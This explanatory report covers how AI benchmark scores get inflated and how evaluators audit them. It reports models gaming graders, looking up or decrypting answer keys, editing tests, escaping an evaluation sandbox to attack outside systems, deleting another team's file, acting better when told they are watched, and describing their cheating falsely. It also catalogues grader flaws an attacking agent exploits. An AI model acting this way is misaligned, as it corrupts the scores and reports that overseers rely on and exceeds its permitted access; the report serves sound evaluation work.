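An auditor who has access only to the model can give it the first half of the marker and ask for the rest. There are 16<sup>16</sup>, or about 18 quintillion, ways to fill in the 16 missing hexadecimal digits, so a correct completion all but proves that the marker was in the training data. The questions may not have been in the data, since the model could have learned the marker from a web page about it.

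A model that can't complete the marker may still have seen the questions. People who post a question on a forum rarely copy the marker with it, and a developer who filters out the marked files keeps the unmarked copies. Markers also work only if developers check for them. In 2023, OpenAI found parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks with a marker in its files, in GPT-4's training data during a contamination check, and left BIG-bench out of the published results.

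### Asking a model to reproduce hidden details

An auditor can also ask a model for benchmark content it couldn't work out from the question, such as the exact text of the reference answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports such an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI put together in 2024.

OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them was from Django, a framework for building websites. The hidden tests for that task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1.

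The company then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, original fix and tests. Over 15 turns, it could change its prompts and the system instructions, and write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task the questioned model had revealed and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". When the grade was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

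Gemini's example is the most convincing. When GPT-5 gave Gemini only the ID of a Django task, Gemini reproduced details of the description and the new rule for valid usernames, along with the exact line numbers. GPT-5.2 got an ID and a hint that the software "shouldn't make a database query when username is None" (no username is supplied). Most of the fix follows from that hint, but GPT-5.2 also made the code stop when the password is missing, which the real fix does and the hint doesn't mention.

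Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function for a task in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a code comment word for word, along with the four lines below it. OpenAI describes this as recalling the change that fixed the problem, but the fix deleted that comment and those lines. They were in the public code before the fix, and any model attempting the task could read them. So this shows that Opus had learned some of Astropy's source code, but it is weaker evidence that Opus had seen the solution.

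OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. It published examples but not how many tasks each model could reproduce, so the audit can't show which model was the most contaminated or how many points any of them gained. OpenAI found less contamination on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix word for word, and recommended that test as a replacement. It has since audited SWE-bench Pro too. A model that recites nothing may still be contaminated, because developers can train a model not to quote and a model can benefit from a solution it has only partly memorized.

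Simpler versions of this test are easier to pass by guessing. Reddy M and Karmakar hid either a word in an MMLU question or one of the wrong answer options, and asked six models to fill in the gap. On average, 72.5% of questions met their criteria for memorisation. But they assumed that a model with no memory of the question would pick the missing word at random from its vocabulary, whereas a good reader can often infer it from the sentence. Reproducing a wrong option exactly is harder, and the models did so 14.2% of the time. Some of those matches could still be guesses, for example when the options are evenly spaced numbers.

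### Faulty tests in the same benchmark

OpenAI also found flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a problem unrelated to training data. It had at least six experienced software engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In 82 of them (59.4%), the tests or the description had serious flaws.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, was tests that accept only one way of writing the code. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation` that the description doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that the description leaves out. For example, one task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three. Another 5.1% had other problems.

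The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model had trouble with them. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, and the audit didn't cover the other 362. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. That would be only 2.7 points above the best score at the time, 80.9%, leaving little room to measure real progress.

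Faulty tests of this kind lower scores and contamination raises them, so a single score can contain both errors. An evaluator can repair or remove a faulty test, but eliminating contamination requires finding tasks the models haven't seen. Repairing the pylint task would at least remove one advantage of contaminated models, which may remember the function's name.

### Scores before and after the training cutoff

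If a benchmark's questions are dated, an auditor can compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training data ends. The 2023 check of GPT-4 on Codeforces problems worked this way. Naman Jain and colleagues reported a similar pattern in *LiveCodeBench* (2024), where a DeepSeek coding model did much worse on problems published on the practice site LeetCode from September 2023 onward. The method needs only ordinary access to the model, a reliable cutoff date and plenty of questions on each side of it.

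A model may score lower on newer questions because they are harder. A second model with a later cutoff can help check this. Suppose model X has training data up to January and scores 70% on earlier questions and 55% on later ones. Model Y has data up to December and scores 74% and 70% on the same two groups. Y's results suggest that the later questions are about 4 points harder, which leaves 11 points of X's 15-point drop unexplained. With 200 questions in each group, and treating the four scores as independent, the standard error of those 11 points is 6.6, which is too large to rule out chance.

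Y is also an imperfect control. If it trained on both groups of questions, memorised answers may have hidden part of the difference in difficulty. A sharp drop in scores at each model's own training cutoff is much better evidence that models have seen the earlier questions than a gradual decline, which could reflect harder questions or unfamiliar topics.

The comparison misses contamination when a "new" question closely resembles an old one or when a developer keeps adding training data after the stated cutoff. It is easy to repeat on benchmarks that regularly add questions, but most benchmarks were released all at once and need a different method.

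### Twin tests

A twin test is a new set of questions matched to an old benchmark in subject and difficulty. If a model does much better on the old questions than on the new ones, contamination or overfitting may have inflated its old score. The auditor only needs to be able to run the model, but writing good questions takes a lot of work. Imbue, an AI company that made private versions of several public tests, had people write every question. It gave the writers passages or science facts to work from and told them to check the facts independently.

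The best-known twin is GSM1k. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI had people write about 1,200 arithmetic word problems to match GSM8K. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites gaps of up to 8% between scores on the two tests. The leading models of the time showed little sign of a gap, so GSM8K scores were inflated more for some models than for others.

To see how much such a gap can prove, take a model that gets 88% of 1,000 old questions right and 82% of 400 new ones. The gap is 6 points, and its standard error is

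√(0.88 × 0.12/1000 + 0.82 × 0.18/400) = 0.022, or 2.2 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 10.3 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The new questions might just be harder, though.

A model whose training ended before the old benchmark came out can help settle this, because it has seen neither set. If such a model scores 60% on the old questions and 57% on the new ones, the twin appears to be 3 points harder, which leaves only 3 of the original 6 points as inflation. The old model's gap has a standard error of 2.9 points, and combining the two models' standard errors raises the uncertainty to 3.6 points (less if the models tend to fail the same questions). The remaining 3 points are therefore compatible with no inflation.

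Jacob Haimes and colleagues included this check in *Benchmark Inflation* (2024), which introduced "retro-holdouts", twins written after a benchmark is public. Before using a twin, they tested whether models released before the benchmark found both sets equally hard, and whether people could tell the old questions from the new. Across 20 models, scores on one part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, differed from scores on its twin by up to 16 points.

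Both studies are from 2024, and repeating GSM1k on today's best models would reveal little. The top models already had reported scores above 95% on GSM8K by mid-2024, and a model that can solve nearly every problem unaided gains almost nothing from having seen the problems before.

Comparisons with newer models often use a second test that doesn't closely match the first. Sharma and Chopra gave GPT-5.4 and four other models 80 programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python. In five obscure languages, including one whose programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, the highest score was 11.2%. Models have far less code to learn from in these languages, but the languages are also awkward by design. Because the tests differ so much in difficulty, an auditor can learn almost nothing about inflation from the 89-point gap.

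An imperfect match matters less when comparing two models. If the twin is 3 points harder for both, subtracting one model's gap from the other's cancels the extra difficulty and leaves the difference in their inflation.

The Soofi S results allow a rough comparison of this kind. In the report by Droste and colleagues, Soofi S beat Nemotron by 1.6 points on HumanEval, an old set of 164 coding exercises, but trailed it by 7.1 points on LBPP, a newer set designed with contamination in mind. LBPP is much harder, but it is harder for both models. The 8.7-point swing is only weak evidence that Soofi S's score was more inflated than Nemotron's on the old test, because with about 160 problems in each set, the swing has a standard error of roughly 7 points. A twin test needs many more questions to detect an 8.7-point difference reliably.

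### Rewording the questions and adding noise

A cheaper way to get new questions is to have a language model reword the old ones. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o paraphrase 100 MMLU questions and gave both versions to six models, all of which are now old. The average score fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. Llama-3.3-70B lost 13.6 points, while GPT-4o gained 8.9, perhaps because it had written the paraphrases. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.2% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing among four options, so something probably went wrong in that run. Even a careful version of this test can miss contamination, because a model that has learned the problem itself may still answer it correctly when it is reworded.

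In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song and colleagues used a more unusual audit to test 12 models on 100 multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark. One copy of the model, the "router", reads each question and passes it on. A second copy, the "worker", answers from what it receives, without seeing the original text.

In the clean condition, a single router passes on the question as completely as it can. In the noisy conditions, one to nine routers each delete some of the useful information, reword the question and add irrelevant material. The worker then gets all their versions. The researchers argue that a worker that hasn't seen the benchmark shouldn't consistently do better in the noisy conditions than in the clean one. If a worker does, the fragments may be helping it recall the original question.

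| Noisy routers | Models scoring above their clean baseline | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 12 | 112 | 150 |
| 5 | 7 of 12 | 137 | 135 |
| 8 | 10 of 12 | 150 | 110 |
| 9 | 8 of 12 | 180 | 116 |

The average score was 3.2 points below the baseline with one noisy router and 5.3 points above it with nine. Qwen3-Next-80B beat its baseline in all nine noisy conditions, Qwen3.5-35B in five (once by 26 points), and DeepSeek-Chat in one. Song and colleagues take these differences between models as a sign that similar scores can deserve different degrees of trust.

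The results fit contamination, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that seeing several versions of a question helps a model answer it. In the fairest comparison, between one noisy router and one clean router, the noise hurt performance, as expected if the models had never seen the questions. The gains appeared only as more routers were added. Nine damaged copies may together contain most of the question, and nine rewordings may help a model understand it. Song and colleagues allow for some benefit from combining copies but assume it is small.

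Counting how often a model beats its baseline also overstates the evidence. If noise made no difference, about half of the models would come out ahead by luck, and roughly half did with up to seven routers. All nine of Qwen3-Next-80B's results are comparisons with the same clean score on 100 questions, so a baseline that was low by chance could put it ahead every time. A gain of 26 points is too large for luck alone, but it could mean that the clean router passed on the questions poorly.

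A rater shouldn't lower a model's score because of this audit until someone rules out these explanations. Two more runs would help a lot: one with nine clean routers, to measure the benefit of extra copies, and one with questions written after the models finished training. If the gains were just as large on the new questions, memory of the benchmark couldn't be the cause.

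## Testing whether a model can find the answers or fool the grader during the test

Even if a model never saw a question in training and can't work it out, it may still find the answer during the test. This was unlikely when running a benchmark meant sending a model a question and reading its reply. But an agent may have a web browser and a command line, and be able to run its own programs. According to CAISI's *Background*, this gives it many more unintended ways to solve a task. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's AI testing centre and part of NIST.) Keeping the questions out of training data doesn't stop a model from finding the answers, because it can look up a benchmark published after its training ended.

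CAISI cites Scale AI, which caught models searching the web for the answers to benchmark questions. Scale AI's paper, *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), reports that blocking Hugging Face, which hosted many of the datasets, lowered performance by about 15% on the questions for which agents had found the dataset. Those were only about 3% of the questions, so the drop over a whole test is about half a point.

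### Runtime lookup and grader gaming

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, sort the cheating that CAISI found into runtime lookup, which they call solution contamination, and grader gaming, in which an answer scores well without doing the task as intended. A better grader can catch gaming, because the answer is wrong or incomplete. Even a perfect grader will accept a looked-up answer, because it is correct, so the evaluator has to cut off the source. Taking the test offline stops only some lookup, since the answer may already be in the test environment. CAISI once found that agents had got the solution to a hacking puzzle from a configuration file that its staff had exposed by accident.

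### CAISI's review of its own transcripts

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a tool for reviewing transcripts, the full records of runs, with the model's messages, its actions and the results. CAISI built the tool because it had too many transcripts to read by hand. Three language models each read a transcript along with the task's intended solution, the original score and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples of what should and shouldn't count. Each model rated from 1 to 10 how confident it was that cheating had occurred. CAISI reported cases whose ratings averaged at least 5, after people confirmed that the cheating was real and had succeeded.

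| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without properly fixing the bug | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (15 tasks) | Disabled a server without using the specified security flaw | 4.8% |

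These rates are lower bounds, because people checked the cases that the tool flagged but not the ones it missed. They also average over models that behaved very differently. On SWE-bench Verified, where each model tried 498 tasks once, CAISI found five successful cases of grader gaming by OpenAI's o4-mini and two of lookup by o3. It found neither kind in the runs of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or a DeepSeek model. These cases added about 1 point to o4-mini's score and about 0.4 to o3's, which is small but enough to reorder models with close scores.

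Failed attempts were much more common. Every model that CAISI tested on Cybench tried to guess the secret string on at least one puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess ever worked. On SWE-bench Verified, several models edited the test files, which had no effect because the scoring system restores the originals before grading. An estimate of inflation should count only successes. Failed attempts are more useful as a warning, since the same behaviour would work on a benchmark with weaker defences.

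All of these runs date from 2025 or earlier, and today's models are far more capable agents.

### Do newer models cheat more or less?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for attempted cheating by five newer models and published the results in July 2026 as *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The paper covers hacking tasks in which a model has to find a hidden string within a simulated network. AISI counted an action as cheating if it was outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. All five models tried to cheat without being prompted to.

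The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The other four percentages are also consistent with 475 runs each. If the runs were independent, each rate has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.6 points, so the three OpenAI models are too close to rank, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is unlikely to be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks the details of each model's training matter a lot.

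In the most alarming case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge none of those results include successful cheating, so these rates don't imply that its scores are 8 to 14 points too high. The rates too are minimums, because AISI's monitor was a language model and may have missed some attempts.

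In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched on 1 December. Gray Swan wrote the test itself, keeps the items private and has run it on 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

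GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% come from different tests, so they don't show that cheating has nearly disappeared at OpenAI. AISI used hacking tasks, which naturally lend themselves to going out of bounds, while Gray Swan used ordinary jobs. Gray Swan also counts some bad behaviour that has little to do with benchmark scores. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent freed up disk space by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. Finding out whether cheating has fallen would require running the July and December models on the same tasks.

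There is also some evidence that a model can behave better when it knows its conduct is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 an obvious chance to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. On a larger test that peralice is helping to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although both scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's test.

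peralice calls this work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with a weak grader that nobody had built as a trap. A rater therefore can't take a model's cheating rate from one test and apply it to another. The rate that matters is the one in the scored runs of the benchmark under review.

### Attacking a benchmark on purpose

CAISI and AISI studied what models did during tests, while a team at the University of California, Berkeley, measured how high an agent could score by cheating alone. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that in April 2026 the team's attacking agent solved no tasks but scored 100% on six of eight agent benchmarks, about 98% on a seventh (GAIA) and 73% on the eighth (OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software).

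The following month the Berkeley researchers released BenchJack, a tool that automates such audits (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*). It directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code and map every point where the grader handles something the tested model can influence. The agent then looks for known types of flaw and builds an attack that scores as high as possible without attempting the tasks. The attack must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only what a model could see and do during a normal run.

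Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks and found 219 flaws, which they sort into eight classes. The last column below counts the benchmarks on which each class made the main attack possible, and some benchmarks appear under two classes.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The model and the grader share an environment, so the model can interfere with grading | 4 |
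| Answers within reach | The model can get at the reference solution | 2 |
| Running untrusted code | The grader executes something the model wrote | 2 |
| Manipulable judge | Text in the answer can sway a grading model | 0 |
| Weak text matching | Keywords can pass for an answer | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scorer checks an easier property than the real goal | 1 |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader believes results that the model could have altered | 4 |
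| Excessive permissions | The model has access that the task doesn't require | 0 |

The attacks got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Only AgentBench, a mixed collection of tasks, stayed below 90%. Most of the 219 flaws affect either a single task or the entire benchmark. The total is therefore a poor measure of how vulnerable a benchmark is, because one flaw in the shared grading code can inflate scores more than dozens of badly written tasks.

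Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all of the original attacks, but when BenchJack attacked again, the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench (a test of command-line work), the new attacks still succeeded widely. Wang and colleagues blame designs that let the agent interfere with the grading, a flaw that a patch can't fix without moving the grader somewhere else. On the four improved benchmarks, three rounds of repair and attack brought the vulnerable share below 10%, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena (a web-browsing test). BenchJack found no further attacks on those two, but a stronger attacker might find some.

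The Berkeley attack's near-100% score shows how much a model could inflate its results if it set out to cheat. CAISI reviewed actual runs by a few 2025 models that mostly didn't set out to cheat, and found only seven successful cases in roughly 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified.

Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project's stored history. Without those answers, its score would be about 61%. Its ability was probably between the two figures, since it might have solved some of the copied tasks unaided.

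### Claude Opus 4.6 and the BrowseComp answer key

Rerunning the affected questions can show how many a model would have solved anyway. Anthropic did this for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Because BrowseComp tests web search, the evaluator can't disconnect the model from the web.

Claude Opus 4.6 got 11 answers by unintended means. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, a summary of Anthropic's investigation, the model came across nine of them in public sources where they had leaked. For the other two, it guessed from the oddly specific question that it was taking a test, then worked out which test. One of these two runs used 40.5 million tokens.

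The Decoder reports that Claude went through known benchmarks and ruled one out after checking 122 of its questions. It eventually identified BrowseComp and found the encrypted answers, along with the key in public code. When its web tool couldn't read the file, it found another copy and decrypted all 1,266 answers. This kind of encryption keeps answers from entering training data by accident, but it can't stop an agent from looking for the key and decrypting them.

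Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions, and Claude still got eight right. The three failures lowered its score by only 0.24 points, so the cheating had little effect on the result. Marking all 11 as failures would have lowered it by 0.87 points.

According to the summary, the rate of unintended solutions was 0.87% when several agents worked together and 0.24% for a single agent, because several agents search more and so have more chances to run into a leak. If two developers report BrowseComp scores with different search budgets, their scores may therefore be inflated by different amounts.

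### How to audit a harness

Before running a test, evaluators should list every file, tool, account and website available to the agent, and everything the grader reads that the agent could change, then compare the list with what the task requires. Wang and colleagues offer a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions, which an engineer who knows the harness can work through with fairly little effort. Evaluators should also check the instructions given to the model. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from CAISI, reports that CAISI's instructions for Cybench had never told models not to look up the answers. CAISI was also running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and discovered this only by reading their transcripts.

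A list like this covers only the routes someone thought of. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. An auditor should test the barriers as well as list them.

**Evaluators can run an agent that does nothing, then one that only cheats.** The do-nothing agent, or null agent, submits an empty answer to every task. It costs almost nothing to run, and its score is what a model could get without doing any work. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In some of those tasks the right response is to change nothing, so an agent that never acts passes.

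The cheating agent takes more work, although BenchJack automates much of it. The agent should run in a sealed copy of the test environment. If it gets a high score, the grader is unsafe. The auditor learns less from a failure, because a better attack may still succeed. The Berkeley team reached only 73% on OSWorld in April, but by May its attack succeeded on more than 90% of the tasks.

**Reading transcripts** shows what models did, but there are often too many to read in full. AISI analysed 6,390 from its safety tests, many of them dozens of pages long. At ten minutes each, one person would need about six months to read them. A small random sample can work if cheating is common. If 10% of transcripts contain cheating, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. At CAISI's rate of 0.2%, the same chance requires about 1,500 transcripts, and a sample of 100 would probably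 contain no cases.

It is better to have language models read every run and people check what the models flag. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested this on programming problems where cheating was easy. A model judge was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating, and hidden extra tests improved detection little. People should also read successes that look odd, such as a weak model solving a very hard task or a run that used far more tokens than the rest.

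Asking the model whether it cheated takes less work but doesn't work well. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. peralice nearly dismissed some correctly flagged runs as grader errors because Fable 5.2 had described its solutions falsely but convincingly.

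An auditor can also slip in a few impossible tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built whole benchmarks this way, and CAISI reports that some leading models cheated on most of the tasks. But this probably overstates how often models cheat on normal tasks, which can be solved honestly. A model that recognises the impossible tasks could bias the result the other way, by not cheating on them but cheating elsewhere.

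An auditor can remove leaked files, block websites, move the grader out of the model's reach and run the test again. Repeating only the tasks where a model succeeded by cheating, as Anthropic did, is cheapest, but it leaves any undetected cheating in the score. Repeating the whole benchmark catches more, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, has rerun coding tests with routes to the answers closed. But a full rerun costs as much as the original and adds random variation. On a 500-task test where a tenth of the results change between runs, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 1.4 points, which would hide an effect the size of BrowseComp's.

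Closing a route can also remove a legitimate tool. CAISI found that models mostly used the internet to install software, and sometimes to read documentation. It now runs coding tests fully offline, but lets models in hacking tests install packages and visit approved sites. If a score falls after such a change, the auditor has to check the transcripts to see whether the model lost access to answers or to legitimate documentation.

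**Both the original and corrected scores are worth reporting.** Suppose model A passes 400 of 500 tasks, or 80%, and model B passes 390, or 78%. Reviewers find that A cheated on 30 of its passes and B on none. On a rerun with the cheating routes closed, A solves 12 of the 30. Its corrected score is 382 out of 500, or 76.4%, which puts B ahead. Publishing only the 80% would lead readers to pick the wrong model, but publishing only the 76.4% would hide the fact that A cheats when it can. Once the rerun is done, publishing both requires no more testing. If there was no rerun, the evaluator can count all 30 as failures, which gives A 74%, but that is probably too harsh.

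Sometimes the two scores are so far apart that neither is very useful. METR (2026) found this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before release, under an agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published summary. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR warned that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating attempts, and that the wording of the harness's prompts could affect how often they occurred.

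## Choosing between public, private, refreshed and live tests

An evaluator can close a route to the answers only after someone finds it, but a benchmark's creators can prevent some score inflation earlier by deciding who can read the questions and how long each one stays in use. Anyone can download a public test, while the creators of a private test hold part of it back. A refreshed test gets new questions on a regular schedule. On a live test, visitors write their own questions and vote on the answers.

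| Design | Inflation it prevents | Inflation it leaves possible | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | None directly, though outsiders can look for it | Contamination, overfitting, runtime lookup | Loses value as the questions spread |
| Private | Accidental contamination, lookup of posted answers | Leaks to funders and model providers, practice on the format | Outsiders can't check the questions or rerun the test |
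| Refreshed | Memorised answers, if the questions are newer than the training data | Practice on the format, lookup once solutions are online | Needs a steady supply of questions, and old scores don't compare with new ones |
| Live | Memorising a fixed answer key | Tuning to voters' tastes, entering many variants, rigged votes | Needs a crowd, and nobody can repeat the same test |

### What to keep secret

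*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) argues that creators should decide separately whether to make a benchmark's content public and whether to make its design public. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key and the formula that combines the results. The design is the explanation of what ability the test measures and the evidence that scores reflect that ability.

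Truong and colleagues map tests by how public their content is on one axis and how public their design is on the other. HELM, a Stanford collection of tests that publishes its prompts and the models' outputs, is in the corner where both are public. SEAL, a set of leaderboards from Scale AI, is in the opposite corner, where both are private. The researchers recommend private content with a public design, which they call the "North Star". The SAT, the American college entrance exam, comes fairly close. Its owner keeps the current questions secret but publishes the test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

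This is a position paper without experiments, and the places on the map are the researchers' judgements. They draw some of their support from economic theory. In one model they cite, people who don't know how much each performance measure will count spread their effort across all of them. But in other models they cite, secrecy backfires, for instance because participants who pool their results can infer the hidden rules and gain an advantage over everyone else.

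The recommendation is also weak on scoring rules. Truong and colleagues count them as content, which they want kept private, but they also want a public design to explain how scores are derived. It seems better to hide the questions and answers and publish the scoring code. BenchJack found its 219 flaws by having an agent read benchmark code, and outsiders could not have run that check on a secret grader.

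There is little direct evidence on how much secrecy helps. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 language model benchmarks and found nearly half saturated, meaning mainly that the top five models' scores were too close to tell apart. Keeping a test private made little difference, but only four of the 60 were private, and models can also saturate a private test without gaming. The saturation categories also depend heavily on one choice about noise. The paper treats a test of *n* questions as if it had √*n*, so 10,000 questions count as 100, to keep huge tests from dominating. With the usual formula, more than 80% of the benchmarks fall into a different category, although their order changes little.

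### Sending private questions to someone else's model

Many private tests hide only part of their content. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning contests, gives entrants the test questions but withholds the answers. Entrants can't copy the answers, but they can still work them out by hand and train on them. Hiding the questions too prevents this. In coding tests, creators can also hide the programs that check the code, so that a model can't write code that passes those checks and does nothing else. But a correct solution may then fail because of a faulty check that outsiders can't see.

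Questions stay fully secret only if the model runs on the evaluator's own machines. ARC Prize does this in its yearly contest, whose winning programs run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the top entry scored 91.25% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, an older test made of visual puzzles. The leading AI companies don't hand over their models, so evaluators have to send the questions to the companies' servers. The SAT has less of this problem, as Truong and colleagues point out, because a student remembers only a few questions, while a company could log every prompt in full.

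ARC Prize therefore tests commercial models on a separate "semi-private" set, and it admits that some of this set may leak over time. It requires companies to keep no data from the test, turns off web search because searches could spread the puzzles, and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), record scores count only on the semi-private and private sets.

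ARC Prize also watches the gap between scores on the public and semi-private puzzles. Models are more likely to have trained on the public ones, so if the gap narrows, the semi-private puzzles may be leaking. The check stops working near the top of the scale, where there's hardly any room for a gap. For example, ARC Prize lists ten entries at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest version.

Keeping questions private also doesn't stop developers from training models on the test's format. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder suggests that the company may have trained it on similar puzzles, which would help explain a large jump in its score. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. That result is consistent with such training, but the two tests may also measure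 somewhat different skills.

Secrecy also makes reruns expensive, because only the test's owner can do them. Claude Opus 4.8's run on the 55 semi-private games cost more than $10,000, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize then changed the standard instructions it gives models but didn't retest the six earlier models, because that would have cost about $40,000. So scores from before and after the change come from slightly different tests.

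### Who had FrontierMath's answers

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test, where earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) later reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that its contract had prevented Epoch AI from saying so until the o3 announcement. The Decoder adds that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed agreements to keep them confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

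According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has both the problems and the solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch AI is allowed to test any model and publish the results. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that drew attention to the deal, quotes a reply in which Epoch AI apologised for the lack of openness and said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material.

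None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But the agreement, as Epoch AI described it, covered only training, so a developer could keep to it and still overfit by using the problems to choose between versions of a model.

Epoch AI can use the holdout set to check for both, but a small holdout detects only large effects. Suppose a model scores about 25% on 300 problems that its developer has seen, and the holdout has 50 problems. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(0.25 × 0.75/300 + 0.25 × 0.75/50), or 6.6 points. The scores would have to differ by about 13 points, half of the model's 25% score, for the difference to be statistically significant.

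In a January 2026 dataset, Our World in Data still noted that OpenAI had exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. Even with that access, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the hardest tier by the middle of the year, with about 75% to Fable's 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. If OpenAI's access inflated GPT-5.5's score at all, Fable's real lead was even larger. A buyer would have a harder choice if OpenAI's model were slightly ahead, because the access could explain the lead.

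### Claude Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

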